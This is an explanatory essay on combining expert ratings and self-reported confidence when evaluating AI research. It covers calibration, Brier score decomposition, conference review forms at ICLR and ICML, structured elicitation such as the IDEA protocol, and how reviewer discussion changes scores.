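# Aggregating expert judgments with self-reported confidence to evaluate AI research

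## What ratings and confidence mean, and how to tell whether they are right

Expert aggregation means combining several people's judgments of one thing into a single judgment. In research, a few people usually read a paper or examine a claim, and each gives a rating (a score, a probability, or a yes or no) and says how sure they are. Giving more weight to the surer people helps only if they all mean the same thing by "sure" and the surer people are right more often, and neither is a safe assumption.

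This problem arises in three settings in AI research. A conference committee selects papers using a handful of reviews of each, and every review includes a score and a confidence number. A forecasting panel assigns probabilities to claims that later turn out true or false, such as that a published finding will hold up in new data. In a safety review, outsiders judge a developer's argument that its AI system is not dangerous. For example, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

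### Four things called confidence

In forecasting, confidence often means the probability that a claim is true. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that opened in 2025, asked teams to give each of a set of published research claims a "confidence score" from 0 to 1. The score was the chance that the claim would replicate, meaning that it would hold up when tested on entirely different data. On this scale, 0.05 is a strong opinion, because it means the team is nearly sure the claim will fail to replicate.

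Psychologists mostly use "confidence" to mean a person's certainty about their own answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, treat it as the probability that one's previous judgment was correct. For a yes-or-no rating, this is easy to convert to a forecaster's probability that the claim is true. Someone who gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, and so answers "no", is 95% sure of that answer. A panel chair who reads the 5% as confidence in the answer will mistake the firmest sceptic for the least confident member. A score out of ten can't be converted this way, because being 90% sure of a 6 has no meaning until someone specifies what would make a 6 correct.

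When the rating is a quantity, reviewers can express confidence by giving an interval, and a narrower interval means more confidence. Fleming and Lau use the example of estimating the distance from London to Manchester. In AI research, a reviewer might estimate how many times faster a laboratory works with AI help. A reviewer who gives a 90% probability that the answer is between 1.5 and 2 is more confident than one who gives the same probability to a range of 1 to 5. Over many such questions, the true value should fall inside about nine in ten of a reviewer's intervals.

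Familiarity with the field is a separate measure because it describes the reviewer and does not depend on a verdict. People can report it before they reach one. For *RATE* (2026), a project on matching reviewers to papers, researchers graded their own expertise after reading only a title and abstract. Reviewers of observing proposals for the ALMA radio telescope in Chile choose between "my field", "some knowledge" and "little or no knowledge". *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) found that reviews by people with limited familiarity were rated about as high in perceived quality as reviews by people working in the field. This is a reason not to assume that a more familiar reviewer will write a better review, but it does not show that expertise is useless, because perceived quality is not accuracy. Conference forms often combine familiarity and certainty into one number.

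A reviewer can be high on some of these and low on others. Suppose a specialist who has studied deception in language models for ten years reviews a paper claiming that a new training method halves the rate of deceptive answers. The paper tests one model on forty prompts. The specialist gives the method a 50% chance of working on other models and thinks the effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 70% reduction, but is almost certain that the right rating is "reject, the evidence is too thin". If the review form has only one box for confidence, the specialist will probably enter the top grade, and a committee could easily misread that as near-certainty that the method fails.

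Similarly, in the safety review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate to establish it. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key domain. A reviewer can therefore believe a claim while finding that the document doesn't support it, so a confidence figure is of little use unless it is clear which of these judgments it refers to.

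### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

When experts state their confidence as probabilities, anyone with a list of outcomes can check their calibration and discrimination. An expert can be good at one and bad at the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated expert rates at 80% should turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false.

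The Brier score takes in both. Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of claim $i$ and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if true and 0 if false. The score is the mean squared difference over $N$ claims:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25. Now sort the claims into groups by stated probability. Group $k$ has $n_k$ claims, all rated $p_k$, of which a fraction $f_k$ turn out true, and $f$ is the fraction true overall. The score then splits into parts, which Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty:

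$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - f_k)^2 \; - \; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - f)^2 \; + \; f(1-f)$$

The last term depends only on the claims, so no forecaster can change it. It is largest when half the claims are true.

Suppose 50 of 100 claims are true. A cautious forecaster says 50% for every claim. A bold forecaster says 90% for 50 of the claims, 35 of which are true, and 10% for the other 50, 15 of which are true. The bold forecaster clearly knows something about which claims are true, but is also badly overconfident.

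| | Cautious | Bold | Bold, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 50% | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% |
| Share that turned out true | 50% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The two tie at 0.25, but the bold forecaster is much more useful to somebody combining their answers, because this kind of overconfidence can be corrected. Replacing every 90% with 70% and every 10% with 30% lowers the bold forecaster's score to 0.21. No relabelling can extract information from the cautious forecaster's answers.

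*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that miscalibration can be corrected as forecasts are made. Each time the forecaster says 90%, the method substitutes the frequency with which earlier 90% claims came true. In the long run this removes at least the whole miscalibration term, whatever pattern the outcomes follow. The method needs a running record of outcomes, so it can't correct a conference reviewer who handles five papers a year, none of which ever gets a definite answer.

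Foster and Hart also explain why good calibration is poor evidence of expertise. A 1998 theorem shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can still guarantee calibrated forecasts, so Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score. This is a sound way to rank forecasters whose forecasts will be used uncorrected, but when choosing whom to listen to, it seems better, judging from the table, to look at the parts of the score as well as the total.

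Fleming and Lau give a more extreme case, which they admit is contrived. A person answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% of them right. She reports 90% confidence on each answer that is right and 80% on each that is wrong. Her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by reporting 60% every time. Yet her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly, and anyone who learned to read her 90% as "right" and her 80% as "wrong" could bring the score to zero.

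Her case also shows that the choice of measure matters. One common measure of discrimination, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses, is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. She scores only ten points on it. Another is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5, and she scores 1, the maximum. For a related reason, Fleming and Lau warn against simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, which also reflect temperament. A shy person who marks everything "low confidence" will show no correlation, even if they privately know which of their answers are more likely to be right.

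Switching between the meanings of confidence can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a panel member gives a 90% probability to fifty claims, of which 80% are true, and 10% to fifty others, none of which are true. Both estimates are ten points too high. But if we restate them as certainty about the person's own yes-or-no answers, the person is 90% sure of each of the hundred answers and gets ninety right, so the calibration looks perfect.

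Optimizing for calibration alone can make predictions worse. Resin re-examined a published method for adjusting the probabilities that image classifiers assign to their labels. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, the method cut measured miscalibration by about 90%, averaged over seven classifiers, which was the best calibration result among the methods he compared. But the share of images for which the correct label got the highest probability fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled.

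The replication competition shows that the parts can change separately on actual research claims. In the first round, the Center for Open Science reports, no team beat 0.25, and the highest-scored fifth of claims replicated only four percentage points more often than the lowest-scored fifth. In the second round, every team's best model beat 0.25, and 78% of the highest-scored fifth replicated, compared with 33% of the lowest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on those two rounds, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. In the third round, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25, although the difference in replication rates was still wide, at 61% for the highest-scored fifth and 29% for the lowest.

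The organisers suspect that poor calibration was the larger part of the problem. Teams had trained on rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but in this round 46% did. The organisers are rightly tentative, because this round had only 41 claims and drew them from a different replication project. Still, a panel that has learned the usual success rate in one pool of papers can wrongly apply it to the next, and its members may all make the same error.

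### What counts as being right

All of these calculations require outcome data, and the source of that data probably matters more than the formula. The usual sources, from strongest to weakest, are a resolved forecast, a replication, the later discovery of an error, agreement with other reviewers, and the committee's final decision.

A resolved forecast comes first because whether the event happens doesn't depend on what the panel thought. But many important questions never resolve, or resolve without showing which forecast was better. If one safety reviewer gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and no catastrophe follows, their squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Both scores look excellent, though the estimates differed by a factor of 100. Other safety questions stay open even in retrospect. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's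 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nearly four months after July, METR still could not determine whether they had, even with extensive access to non-public data.

The next check is replication, whose main advantage is that the new data don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. But a replication can fail because the sample was small or the new population was different, and it can succeed even when the original explanation is wrong. The Center for Open Science itself describes replicability as just one part of what makes a finding trustworthy.

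An error found later can show convincingly that reviewers were wrong, as when someone finds a hole in a proof they vouched for. The absence of a known error is weaker evidence that they were right, because perhaps nobody has read the paper closely. Errors also tend to settle narrower points than people hope. METR noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. Anyone with the survey could confirm the mistake, but METR still accepted the report's overall conclusion.

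Agreement between reviewers is much weaker evidence, because reviewers can share a mistake. Suppose a reviewer's score is the paper's true quality, plus an error that all the reviewers make, plus an error of the reviewer's own:

$$r_i = q + s + e_i$$

The difference between two reviewers' scores is $e_i - e_j$, because the paper's quality $q$ and the shared error $s$ cancel. A chair can therefore use agreement to estimate the size of the individual errors, but not of the shared error. If three of four reviewers miss that a paper's test questions leaked into its training data, the fourth, who noticed, will look like the least reliable of the group when judged by agreement.

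Researchers still judge reviewers by how close their scores are to the average, largely because the data are easy to get. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) compared reviewers by how close they came to the community's average score for a paper. Reviewers whose own scores as authors fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles came closer than those in the top or bottom tenth. This pattern could appear because middling authors are the best judges or because the strongest authors kept spotting flaws that everyone else missed, and distance from the average doesn't show which explanation is right.

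The final decision is the weakest standard for checking ratings, because the committee bases it partly on those same ratings. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, the rating is itself a recommendation on acceptance. On the scale reproduced in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a 6 means "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and a 5 means marginally below it. Acceptance also doesn't mean the same thing in every research area. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) standardised scores within each area and found that 79% of the spread in acceptance rates between areas remained.

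Final decisions are an even more circular test of confidence, because chairs see the confidence numbers and many presumably lean towards the reviewers who sound sure. If a chair simply followed the most confident reviewer on every paper, the final decisions would always agree with those reviewers, even if they had picked their scores at random.

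## Asking reviewers for a judgment and a confidence

Much of the trouble with combining expert judgments starts when someone writes the review form. That person has to choose the question, the answer scale, and whether reviewers answer before they talk to each other, afterwards, or both.

### The question

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest to what had happened. On average, they expected 23% to pick the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

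The probability an expert gives a scenario differs from the share of the panel they expect to pick it, and nobody can work out the probability from the expected share alone. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to pick that scenario if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. This expert should predict that 22% of the panel will pick it, because 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 15 = 22. Another expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance but trusts the panel more, expecting 90% to pick it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, and so also predicts 22%.

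Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. The wording was odd because there is no objective measure of which scenario came closest. The institute used the panel's later opinion as the answer so that it could reward experts for accuracy. There was also a smaller error, since "best match" is weaker than "came true". The rapid scenario included AI independently developing new cures for cancer, but it could be the closest of the three even if that didn't happen.

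Careful checking doesn't catch every such problem. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the questions for clarity, but two were still ambiguous, which became obvious only when the first answers varied wildly.

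For a research paper, it is safest to ask about one thing at a time. The specialist in deception from the previous section could answer two questions: "Does the evidence in the paper support its main claim?" and "If another team tests the method on two other models within a year, how likely is it to cut deceptive answers by at least a quarter on both?" Somebody can check the second answer against the other team's results.

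### What the 1 to 5 scale mixes together

Conferences usually ask reviewers for a rating and then for their confidence in it. In 2026 ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used the same 1 to 5 confidence scale that ICLR had used in 2024. The scale's wording covers four different things.

| Grade | Certainty about the assessment | Understanding of the paper | Knowledge of related work | Mathematics and other details |
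|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain | Not mentioned | Very familiar | Checked carefully |
| 4 | Confident, not absolutely certain | Gaps unlikely | Gaps unlikely | Not mentioned |
| 3 | Fairly confident | Gaps possible | Gaps possible | Not checked carefully |
| 2 | Willing to defend it | Quite likely missed central parts | Gaps quite likely | Not checked carefully |
| 1 | Educated guess | Paper hard to understand | Paper outside the reviewer's area | Not checked carefully |

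The descriptions of grades 1 and 2 use "or" to combine trouble understanding the paper with gaps in knowledge of the field. A chair who sees a 2 therefore can't tell whether the reviewer missed the point of the paper or just hadn't read some earlier work.

Some reviewers have no accurate grade to choose. For example, a mathematician might check every line of a proof and find a mistake, but not know the related work. Grade 5 is for reviewers who know that work, grade 4 is for those who are unlikely to have gaps in their knowledge of it, and grades 1 to 3 are all for those who didn't check the mathematics carefully. The mathematician may well settle for a 3, even though the committee badly needs to hear from them.

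The confidence grades also don't correspond to stated probabilities. If reviewers who choose 4 are right 70% of the time, we can't say whether they are overconfident, because "confident, but not absolutely certain" doesn't specify how often they should be right. A chair with outcome data could test discrimination by checking whether the 4s are right more often than the 3s, but couldn't test calibration. We also have no reason to think that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which matters when a chair multiplies ratings by grades.

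In 2025, ICML replaced the overall confidence grade with separate questions, which reviewers answered in their own words, about which proofs and experimental designs they had checked and how well they knew the literature. The conference went back to the single number a year later. The separate questions seem better for a chair facing a disputed proof, because the answers show which reviewers checked it. But free text is hard to average, and none of the 2025 questions covered how likely the reviewer thought the recommendation was to be right. A form could easily include both tick boxes for what the reviewer checked and a probability that the recommendation is right.

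### Confidence grades and the text of reviews

Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, compared confidence grades with the text of about 34,000 reviews, nearly all from ICLR. They trained a classifier to find hedged sentences, which express uncertainty with words like "seems" or "not sure". It classified about 88% of test sentences correctly, compared with about 74% for always answering "not hedged".

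Wu and colleagues conclude that confidence grades and review text are highly consistent. Length fits this conclusion, since the average review grows from 239 words at grade 1 to 511 at grade 5. The hedging results are much less convincing. Reviews at grade 1 contain 2 hedged sentences out of 12 on average, and reviews at grade 5 contain 5 out of 27, so the most confident reviewers hedge at least as large a share of their sentences. They suggest that experts are more aware of a paper's limitations and hedge to acknowledge them. That may be true, but less hedging by confident reviewers would also have counted as consistent.

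Hedges are also poor evidence of how sure a reviewer is about a verdict. A reviewer who writes "It is unclear whether the authors tuned the baselines" may be completely certain that this is a reason to reject. One of the study's examples of a mismatch is a grade 5 review with a long list of technical questions for the authors, but a reviewer who knew the topic very well might write such a list.

Still, reviewers don't seem to pick their grades at random. Clarity makes up 27% of the topics in hedged sentences at grade 1 and 18% at grade 5, as we would expect if low grades often come from people who struggled to follow the paper. Comparison with earlier work is the topic that correlates most with confidence, though only at 0.13. The grade therefore probably carries a little information about how well a reviewer understood the paper and knows the field.

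None of this shows that confident reviewers are right more often. The study also found that each extra grade of confidence goes with about 11% lower odds of acceptance, and treats this as a sign that reviewing is reliable. The simpler explanation is that confident reviewers are harsher, since chairs base decisions partly on those reviewers' ratings.

### Probabilities and intervals

Numbers avoid the vagueness of the grades, and the right kind of number depends on the question. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes asking for the probability of an event from asking for the value of something measurable.

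For a yes-or-no claim, one probability is enough. If reviewers also grade their confidence from 1 to 5, it is unclear what an answer like "60%, confidence 2" means. Some procedures ask for bounds around the probability, such as 60% with a range of 40% to 80%. A chair can use the range to judge how far the reviewer might move with more information, but no single outcome can show that the range was wrong, because the claim turns out either true or false.

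For a quantity, the form should ask for an interval. Reviewers can nearly always be right by giving enormous intervals, so Hemming and colleagues score them on width as well as on how often they contain the truth. In practice the more common problem is that people's intervals are too narrow. To reduce this overconfidence, the reef study used a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
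2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How sure are you, as a percentage, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Because people choose different percentages in the last step, their intervals aren't directly comparable. The organiser rescales them all to the same level, usually 80%. If $l$, $b$ and $u$ are the lowest, best and highest values and $m$ is the stated percentage, the new bounds are:

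$$l_{80} = b - (b - l)\,\frac{80}{m} \qquad\qquad u_{80} = b + (u - b)\,\frac{80}{m}$$

Suppose two reviewers estimate how many times faster a laboratory works with AI help.

| | Lowest | Best | Highest | How sure | Rescaled to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 50% | 1.16 to 3.08 |
| Reviewer B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 90% | 1.27 to 2.87 |

Reviewer A's interval is narrower, so A looks more confident than Reviewer B, but A is less confident when both intervals are converted to the same confidence level.

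Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people are less overconfident when they have to name their own confidence level. This is a reason to let people choose a percentage, even if it is later overridden.

The rescaling is crude because it assumes that an interval's width grows in proportion to the stated percentage. If A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, going from 50% to 80% would widen the interval by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.6 here. Hemming and colleagues reply that fancier methods make little difference to the graphs they show participants, who can change any rescaled interval that doesn't match what they believe. That's a good defence when the intervals only serve to start a discussion, but it would be weaker if somebody later used the widths as weights.

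### Private answers, discussion and revised answers

The four-step question is part of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of structured elicitation, which is a fixed procedure for collecting expert judgments. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why the answers differ. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these without requiring the experts to agree.

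The private first round matters because averaging works by cancelling people's separate errors. If a senior researcher speaks first and the others adjust towards that opinion, they all share some of the same error, which averaging can't remove. For this reason, Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues (2022), in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, warn about deference to high-status or particularly vocal members and recommend keeping judgments anonymous.

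In the reef study, discussion helped participants correct mistakes. One question asked how many starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. During the discussion, one participant realised that their answer of 60 was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another, who had misjudged where the reef was, lowered their estimate to 4. Both revised estimates were still above the true figure of 0.14, but the first participant's error had fallen from almost 60 to about 0.5.

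Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate. The groups' 80% intervals contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% of the time afterwards. People typically changed their intervals on seven of the 13 questions that had answers, and their best estimates on three. This suggests that a form should ask for both the judgment and the confidence again after discussion.

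The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from giving people a second try. It also gives little support for relying on people who call themselves experts. Participants rated their own knowledge of five subject areas from 0 to 10, and these ratings did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any area.

*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same approach to published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. In a validation study, groups correctly classified 84% of claims as likely to replicate or not, with an AUC of 0.94. This AUC is far above the median of 0.66 in the second round of the replication competition described earlier, although the claims were different. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* attributes part of the accuracy in a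 related study to feedback, shared information and the chance to revise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach with expert panels on AI cyber risk.

Marcoci and colleagues want journals to run peer review this way. It would not necessarily require more reviewers, since most structured elicitations use three to seven experts and papers already get about 3.5 reviews on average. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the benefits carry over to peer review.

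### What discussion does to conference scores

Conferences already follow similar steps. For its 2026 conference, ICLR asked reviewers to submit a first recommendation, discuss the paper with its authors and the other reviewers for about three weeks, join a meeting if the paper was borderline, and then give a final recommendation. But authors want higher scores, whereas nobody on the reef panel gained from a higher starfish count. Authors can also see whether a reviewer has changed their recommendation, and no later measurement can show what the score should have been.

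When reviewers change their scores at this stage, they almost always raise them. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that on papers that reached a decision in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those that were at least 2.5 points above.

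This made reviewers agree much more, which would be an improvement if they had learned something about the papers. Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to test what the score changes would do without any learning. They fitted a model to the first-round ratings, in which a paper's quality is what its reviewers' ratings have in common, and a paper belongs on the accepted list if its quality is in the top 32%. They then gave each simulated review a new rating, drawn at random from the final ratings of real reviews that had started with the same score and about as far from the other reviews of their paper. The draw used no other information about the paper.

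| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews of a paper, first round | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| The same, after the replay | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The same, after the real discussion | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Share of selected papers that belonged, first round | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| The same, after the replay | 59.6% | 57.7% |

So agreement rose and the selection got worse. This can happen when a critic gives in to the other reviewers. Suppose one paper has ratings of 6, 6, 6 and 6, and another has 8, 6, 6 and 3. The first is ahead, with an average of 6 against 5.75. If the second paper's lone critic changes the 3 to a 6, its average becomes 6.5 and it moves ahead. Its reviewers now agree more, but if the critic was right, the selection is worse.

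We can't use the replay to determine whether real discussions made selection worse, because it leaves out everything reviewers learned from them. Authors sometimes clear up a misreading or add a missing experiment, and then the higher score is deserved. Agreement also rose more in reality than in the replay, but the public scores don't show whether the extra agreement came from learning or from more pressure to conform.

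Some evidence suggests that reviewers don't learn much from discussion. In 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two independent committees. If discussion had corrected many mistakes about these papers, the committees' scores should have moved closer together. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after.

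*Paper Copilot* (2025) found that the rebuttal stage at ICLR 2025 mainly changed overall ratings and had less effect on the scores for specific dimensions of a paper. If authors were convincing reviewers that their experiments were sound, we might expect these scores to rise too, but reviewers may not bother to update them all.

Organisers should keep the private first-round answers whatever effect discussion has, because the final answers can hide a problem. Arbuzov and colleagues measured review noise, the variance among reviews of one paper divided by the variance in quality between papers. In ICLR's first-round ratings, this noise rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 3.58 in 2025. In the final ratings, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.7 from 2018 to 2025 with no detectable trend, so the final ratings alone would not have shown the rise.

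## Checking confidence against the record in conference peer review

ICLR publishes each reviewer's rating and stated confidence, but there is no public record of whether the rating was right. Researchers have mostly compared confidence with the other reviews of the same paper or with the committee's decision. These are the two weakest standards of accuracy described earlier, and confident reviewers could do well on both while all making the same mistake.

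### Agreement between confident reviewers

*Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* paired reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2023, which had 3,798 papers with an average of 3.8 reviews each. The two scores had a correlation of 0.36 across all pairs, 0.24 when both reviewers reported confidence 2, and 0.49 when both reported confidence 5. This suggests a big advantage for confident reviewers, but its size is uncertain because only 10% of reviewers chose 5. If the two reviewers' confidence levels are independent, both will choose 5 in about 1% of pairs, or roughly 200, so the 0.49 could easily be off by 0.1.

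The paper doesn't specify whether these scores were given before or after discussion, but they look like final scores. Figures from Arbuzov and colleagues for the same year, excluding withdrawn papers, imply a correlation of about 0.24 in the first round and 0.38 at the end.

The timing matters because final scores aren't independent opinions. In 2023, reviewers raised 1,532 ratings on accepted papers and lowered only 22. On rejected papers, they raised 747 and lowered 197. This widened the gap between accepted and rejected papers, which raises the correlation even if the reviewers of each paper agree no more than before. When Arbuzov and colleagues let only the ratings of accepted papers change, they reproduced nearly all of the rise in agreement. The records don't show whether the higher ratings led to the acceptances or followed them. We also can't tell how much of the 0.49 was there before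 reviewers read each other's reviews.

Arbuzov and colleagues avoided this problem by using first-round ratings. They compared review noise between pairs of confident reviewers (4 or 5) and pairs of less confident reviewers (1 to 3).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: variance among a paper's reviews | 2.34 | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Confident: variance between papers | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
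| Confident: review noise | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Less confident: variance among a paper's reviews | 2.02 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Less confident: variance between papers | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Less confident: review noise | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The confident pairs were less noisy every year. In 2023, their noise corresponded to a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the others. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.49 and 0.24, partly because the grades were merged into two groups.

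Confident reviewers of the same paper were slightly further apart in rating points than less confident ones. In 2023, two confident reviewers typically differed by about 2.2 points, compared with 2.0 for less confident reviewers. Confident reviewers' ratings count as less noisy only because they varied much more from paper to paper. So a chair shouldn't expect two confident reviews of a paper to be closer together than two hesitant ones.

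Giving papers a wide range of scores could be a sign of skill, since someone who knows the field should be better at telling a strong paper from a weak one. But the two groups of pairs reviewed partly different papers, and perhaps those that attract two confident reviewers vary more in quality. Of the 4,833 papers reviewed in 2023, 3,537 had at least two confident reviewers and 2,359 had at least two less confident ones, so at least 1,063 had two of each. Comparing the two kinds of reviewer on those papers alone would settle whether the difference in papers explains the wider range.

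Higher agreement among confident reviewers wouldn't settle whether they were right, because specialists may share tastes as well as knowledge. Suppose the true variance in quality is 0.50 and the less confident reviewers share no errors. One of their ratings then has a correlation of 0.45 with quality. The confident reviewers' ratings have an extra 0.36 of variance between papers, and these reviewers agree with each other to the same degree whatever its source. If all of it comes from seeing quality more clearly, one of their ratings has a correlation of 0.52 with quality. If it all comes from a shared liking for a fashionable method, the correlation is only 0.40, lower than for the less confident group.

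### Why the advantage shrank

Less confident pairs were 1.48 times as noisy as confident pairs in 2023, 1.59 times in 2024 and 1.30 times in 2025. The gap grew in 2024 and shrank only in 2025, so the decline is not a trend.

The variance between papers in confident reviewers' ratings fell by 37%. In 2023, reviewers at confidence 5 gave an 8 or a 10 in 9.8% of their ratings, and by 2025 this was down to 5.4%. Confident reviewers didn't become more erratic, since the variance among their ratings of a single paper fell slightly. People also didn't start claiming confidence more freely, as 59.2% of reviews were at confidence 4 or 5 in 2023 and 60.2% in 2025.

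Agreement between reviewers depends on how different the papers are as well as on how good the reviewers are. Two people guessing strangers' ages will put a group of toddlers, students and pensioners in much the same order, but the same two people will hardly agree on the order of a group in their early thirties.

This explains why everyone's agreement fell, but it doesn't fully explain why confident reviewers lost some of their lead. The variance between papers fell by 28% for the less confident reviewers and by more for the confident ones. If it had fallen by 28% for both groups, the ratio in 2025 would have been about 1.5, as in 2023. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether the new submissions were more mediocre or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8. One guess is that either change would affect specialists most, because they may have been the people who used to recognise outstanding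 papers.

### Confidence and harshness

More confident reviewers tend to give lower scores. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that at ICLR from 2017 to 2019, reviews at the lowest confidence level averaged 5.7 out of 10 and reviews at the highest level averaged 5.0. The 2023 data in *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* show the same tendency, with a correlation of −0.115 between confidence and score. This correlation is weak, with confidence accounting for just over 1% of the variance in scores. The pattern isn't perfectly regular either. In 2020, when ICLR asked about experience on a four-level scale, the most and least experienced reviewers had more similar score distributions than any other two levels.

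Confident reviewers also give more extreme scores. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, measured how far the scores in 4,332 ICLR 2019 reviews were from 5, which they treat as the middle of the scale. The correlation between this distance and confidence was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). They didn't separate high scores from low ones, but the first-round ratings from 2023 suggest that the extra extreme scores are mostly low, because reviewers at confidence 5 gave an 8 or a 10 less often than reviewers in general (9.8% compared with 12.4%).

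Wu and colleagues found that each extra grade of confidence was associated with 11% lower odds of acceptance. About a third of the papers in their data were accepted, and 11% lower odds would turn a 33% chance of acceptance into about 30%, a drop of about three percentage points. *Paper Copilot* found that outcomes changed little across confidence levels, while ratings separated accepted from rejected papers much more clearly. The two results are compatible, because such a small difference would be hard to see in charts like *Paper Copilot*'s.

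None of these studies of harshness has a standard for judging whether the scores were accurate. A lower score is better only if the paper deserved it, so it matters why confident reviewers are harsher.

Experts may be seeing flaws that other people miss. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the negative share of hedged comments in reviews rises from 61% at grade 1 to 71% at grade 5, but reviewers who were merely harsher would write the same way. If the flaws were real, we might also expect other reviewers to lower their own scores after reading about them, and as described earlier, they almost never do. This isn't strong evidence against the experts, because authors may have fixed the flaws, and a reviewer gains little by lowering a score that the authors have already seen.

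Another possibility is that a reviewer's verdict affects their confidence. Almost anyone would feel sure about rejecting a paper that doesn't compare its method with any other, and some papers are just as easy to accept. Confident reviewers would then give more extreme scores. They would also give lower scores on average, because clear rejections are much more common than clear acceptances. In the first round of ICLR 2023, 31% of ratings were a 1 or a 3, and only 12% were an 8 or a 10. The rest were a 5 or a 6, on either side of the threshold. Suppose every reviewer who gives a 5 or a 6 reports a confidence of 3, and everybody else reports a 4. The confident reviewers' average rating would be 4.3 and the others' would be 5.4, even if nobody was harsh. The actual gap between the highest and lowest confidence levels at ICLR from 2017 to 2019 was 0.7 points, so a much weaker version of this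 effect could account for it.

Or perhaps weak papers get more confident reviewers. An incremental paper on a crowded topic can go to reviewers who know it well, while a really new idea may have no specialists yet. *Paper Quality Assessment* interprets its negative correlation this way, as a sign that better papers receive less confident reviews.

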